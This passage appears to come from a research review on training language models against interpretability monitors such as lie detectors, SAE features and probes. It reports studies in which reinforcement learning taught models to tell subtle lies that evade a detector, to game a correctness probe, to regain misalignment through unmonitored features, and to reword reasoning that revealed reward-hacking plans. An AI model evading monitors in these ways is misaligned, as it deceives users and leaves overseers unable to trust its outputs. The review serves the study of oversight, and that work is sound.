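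A developer who chose features for harmful requests in the base model would therefore miss most of the features that matter for refusal in the chat model. The old features may still work as detectors, since a feature can drop out of the top 64 and still respond to harm, but Galichin and colleagues did not test this. The overlap may also look smaller than it is, because base models have no marker for the end of the user's turn and so the two models had to be read at different tokens.

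Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a feature still tracks the concept in its label. Anyone who reuses an SAE feature after a model update should recheck the text that activates it. Raw directions need the same check, since chat training also moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood in the models that Ying and colleagues studied.

### Rewarding answers that pass a lie detector

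Training puts pressure on a monitor when the monitor's score affects which answers the model learns to give. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes the usual worry, known as Goodhart's law, that a monitor may become unreliable once it is a training target.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when this happens. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

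The researchers trained a linear lie detector on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and used it to help label the rest. The set-up imitates a company whose ordinary reviewers prefer a pleasant lie to an unwelcome truth. Experts recognise the lies but cost more, so they review only the answers that the detector flags. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

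Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies, and chance alone decides which ones. The average reward for lying is then

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than the reward of 1 for the truth only if t is below one third. A detector that catches 60% of lies should therefore be more than good enough to make honesty earn a higher reward than lying.

When Cundy and Gleave trained a model with reinforcement learning, the lie detector wasn't nearly good enough to keep it honest. The trained model lied in over 85% of its answers once the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies.

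The calculation fails because detectors don't miss lies at random. Suppose 70% of the lies in the data are blunt and 30% are subtle, and the detector catches all the blunt ones and none of the subtle ones. Then t is 0.7, and a model that picks its lies at random earns −0.1 on average, but a model that tells only subtle lies earns 2 every time. t describes the lies in the original data, and training can lead the model to tell very different ones.

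Whether the model finds the lies that pass depends on how much it can explore. Cundy and Gleave used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question. A reward model trained on the labels scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This is *on-policy* training because the model learns from its own answers. If one of its lies scores high, it learns to tell more like it. They also tried DPO, the method that others used to make GPT-2 less toxic. Here it was *off-policy*, because the model learned only from the fixed pairs in the data and could not try new lies to see whether they passed.

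| Training | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

Off-policy models lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. They lied gradually more often as the detector got worse, roughly in step with how often the labels favoured lies. They seem to have learned how often lies were preferred without learning which lies the detector would miss.

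On-policy training was fairly safe with a very good detector, probably because the reward model's training data then contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to reward them. But Cundy and Gleave had to raise the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% to catch about 91% of lies instead of about 68%.

The penalty for moving away from a *reference model* mattered as well. Here the reference was a copy of the model before reinforcement learning, and the training maximised

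reward − β × divergence from the reference model

where the divergence measures how differently the two models would continue the same text. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, values of β below 0.05 gave a model that told undetected lies about 90% of the time, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. When the detector caught about 90%, β made much less difference.

This penalty encourages honesty only because it keeps the model close to a reference model that is fairly honest. If the reference model lied often, the penalty would preserve the lying. Cundy and Gleave also doubt whether such a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, because developers have been using smaller and smaller values of β to train reasoning models.

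The detector still had some use after training. In the run where 93% of the answers were lies, nearly all the lies scored below the threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave always scored an answer by running its text through the original model, so the detector never read the activations of the model being trained. The trained model must therefore have evaded the detector through what it wrote.

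The study used simulated reviewers, one dataset, and models with at most 8 billion parameters. It also tested the detector on the same kind of lie it had learned from, which is easier to detect than an unfamiliar kind. The probes in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* caught only 9% and 2% of two Llama models' spontaneous lies. At those rates, even a model that lied at random would gain under Cundy and Gleave's rewards.

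### Hallucination probes that kept working

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a better outcome at Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, they trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own *hallucinations*, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Two monitoring probes located the factual claims in an answer and estimated which ones were false. When these probes flagged a claim, the model had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two separate reward probes then judged the retraction or correction, and their score was the main part of the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro had provided the labels for all four probes, using web search to check the claims.

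The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of these percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vague.

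During training, the model wrote a correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processed the text, and the reward probes scored the copy's activations. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter post about the same work, explains that the model could therefore raise its reward only by changing its text, not its own activations.

After training, the researchers applied the monitoring probes to the trained model's own activations. Between 85% and 88% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. The probes were still useful, but these figures don't show whether they had become less accurate. The reward probes were a harder test, because training had never rewarded the model for lowering the monitoring probes' scores. When the researchers used the reward probes to pick the best of 32 corrections, the results were about equally good whether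 they applied the probes to the trained model or to the frozen copy.

Using a frozen copy can't fully explain this success, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model and on-policy training still defeated it. Incentives may have mattered more. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie received twice the reward of a truthful answer, while a bad correction that evaded Goodfire's probes received no more reward than a good one with the same score. Prasad and colleagues think correcting claims was simply easier to learn than evading the probes, though they accept that this might change with more training.

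### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

In a student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on puzzles that require combining three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether its answer would be correct. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

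When the probe's score was then used as the entire reward, the average score rose to 0.99 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a run that started from an earlier version of the model, accuracy fell from 29% to 7%. Correct answers in the probe's training data had tended to come with a certain style of reasoning, and the probe had partly learned to recognise this style. By the end of the run from the earlier version, every answer had the style, correct or not.

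The AUROC of 0.98 did not reveal this problem because it measured how well the probe ranked answers the model gave before the training. Using the probe to choose among those answers is safe because it has already scored many like them. Training the model on the probe's score keeps producing new kinds of answers, until the probe scores some of them wrongly. Here too the probe read a separate copy of the model, although Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced that copy with the latest version at every round.

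Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result from a program that checks the sum, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. Accuracy then reached 61%, compared with 58% for training with the program alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting the probe select four of every eight answers for training was also safe, as long as the program still graded them. But no such program exists for deception, and a developer who had one would have little need for the probe. These training experiments also used only the smallest model.

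A probe can also influence training by filtering the data. In Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, preference training had made the open model OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. The researchers used a probe to find the training examples responsible, removed them and trained the model again, which reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Filtering should put less optimization pressure on the probe than using it as a reward, because the model isn't trained on the probe's scores of its own answers.

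### Training that suppresses the feature

Some training penalises the feature itself. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried this in *BLOCK-EM* to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned, and then looked for SAE features whose activity had changed, much as OpenAI did when it found the toxic persona feature. They kept 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

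They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that had risen with misalignment, the penalty at each token was

λ × (activation now − activation in the original model)²

whenever the feature was above its original level, and zero otherwise. For features that had fallen with misalignment, the penalty applied to falls instead. The constant λ sets how strong the penalty is.

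Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, with 12% of the answers incoherent. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model on bad advice about other subjects or on insecure code. At one fairly strong setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six subjects. The models still learned the narrow bad behaviour in their training data, as intended, so the penalty had not just stopped them from learning.

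The results above come from a single pass through the training data. With more passes, misaligned answers gradually became common again, even under strong penalties.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the cause of the returning misalignment was already present at layer 20 of 32, where they had applied the penalty. Misalignment returned even when they froze the later layers, so it did not depend on changes there. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's at each step of generation. They then searched layer 20 again and found new features that could control misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower. Misalignment had apparently returned through features that the original penalty did not cover.

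They consider it less likely that the original features had changed meaning, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. But Galichin and colleagues found feature drift even where reconstruction was good, so the reconstruction is weak evidence, and the new features are better evidence.

A monitor built from the original 20 features would probably have missed the return of misalignment, because the penalty held those features near their normal levels. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test the features as monitors, so this is an inference from how the penalty works.

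*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that training a model against probes can work better when the probes are updated along with the model. In this training, the model writes answers and a penalty pushes its activations towards the harmless or honest side of a probe. With frozen probes, the activations crossed to the harmless side, but many of the answers stayed harmful. When the researchers kept refitting the probes to the model's current activations, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave far fewer harmful answers, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became more honest on the MASK benchmark.

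After this training, a newly fitted probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model, which is good evidence that training against probes need not erase the concept from the activations. But fitting a new probe takes labelled examples, as did the refitting during training, whose examples included 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers for the harmfulness probes. A developer who reuses a feature because such examples don't exist can't refit it, so the results for frozen probes are more relevant.

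Penalising written reasoning has had a similar effect. Cundy and Gleave describe an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to reward hack. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

That experiment was about text, which a model can change without changing what it does. Activations may be harder to disguise, since the model computes its actions from them. But a monitor measures only one direction or a few features, and the results with frozen probes and BLOCK-EM suggest that a model can therefore still behave badly while scoring low.

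### Keeping some monitors out of training

Most of the detectors in these training experiments were built for the risk they were used to detect. Cundy and Gleave trained their detector on the same kind of lies it later had to catch, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose features because those features controlled misalignment. The honesty probes that improved MASK scores were trained on lies told on instruction, but they were still used to detect lying. Nobody in these studies trained a model against a feature such as "desperate" and then checked whether the model cheated less, so the evidence on reused features is indirect.

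Reused features would probably do worse under training pressure, because they usually catch fewer bad cases. A feature with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of bad cases at a 1% false positive rate, if scores follow bell curves. Under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, a monitor must catch one third of bad cases for honesty to get more reward than lying, so this feature would fall short even if the model never learned which cases the monitor misses. A reused feature is also less closely tied to the misconduct. A model could lower its "desperate" score and still cheat.

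Developers have good reason to keep some monitors out of training entirely. If a developer trains on every monitor and all the scores fall, the model may have improved or it may have learned to evade them, and the developer has no independent monitor left to check which happened. Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring for this reason. Goodfire compares interpretability to a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training to measure what a model has really learned.

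Suppose a developer trains a model against one lie detector and holds back another built from different data. If only the first detector's scores fall, the model has probably learned to evade it. If both fall, the model may be lying less, but the detectors may instead be so similar that evading one also evades the other. The developer can check for this beforehand by comparing their scores on ordinary traffic. The held-out detector may also have lost accuracy, as Duan's probes did even though the model wasn't trained against them. To rule this out, the developer needs fresh transcripts in which the model is known to have lied.

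Training can still put some selection pressure on a held-out monitor. Anthropic never used its feature flags as a reward for Claude Mythos Preview, but it did sometimes fix training problems it had found through them. If developers keep adjusting the training until the flags stop, they may select for a model that doesn't trigger them. This pressure is much weaker than that from a reward, because people make only a limited number of these choices and can read the transcripts to find the real cause. It would be stronger if an automated system chose between many training runs by how often each triggered the flags.

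Holding back a good probe from training means giving up a cheap source of rewards. Prasad and colleagues estimate that their probes provided rewards for 300 training steps at a cost of about $3,800, while Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. That saving and the results from refitted probes are a reasonable argument against completely banning training with monitors. The argument is much weaker for reused features, which would make poor rewards anyway. A developer could therefore train with one well-tested probe and reserve all the reused features for monitoring.
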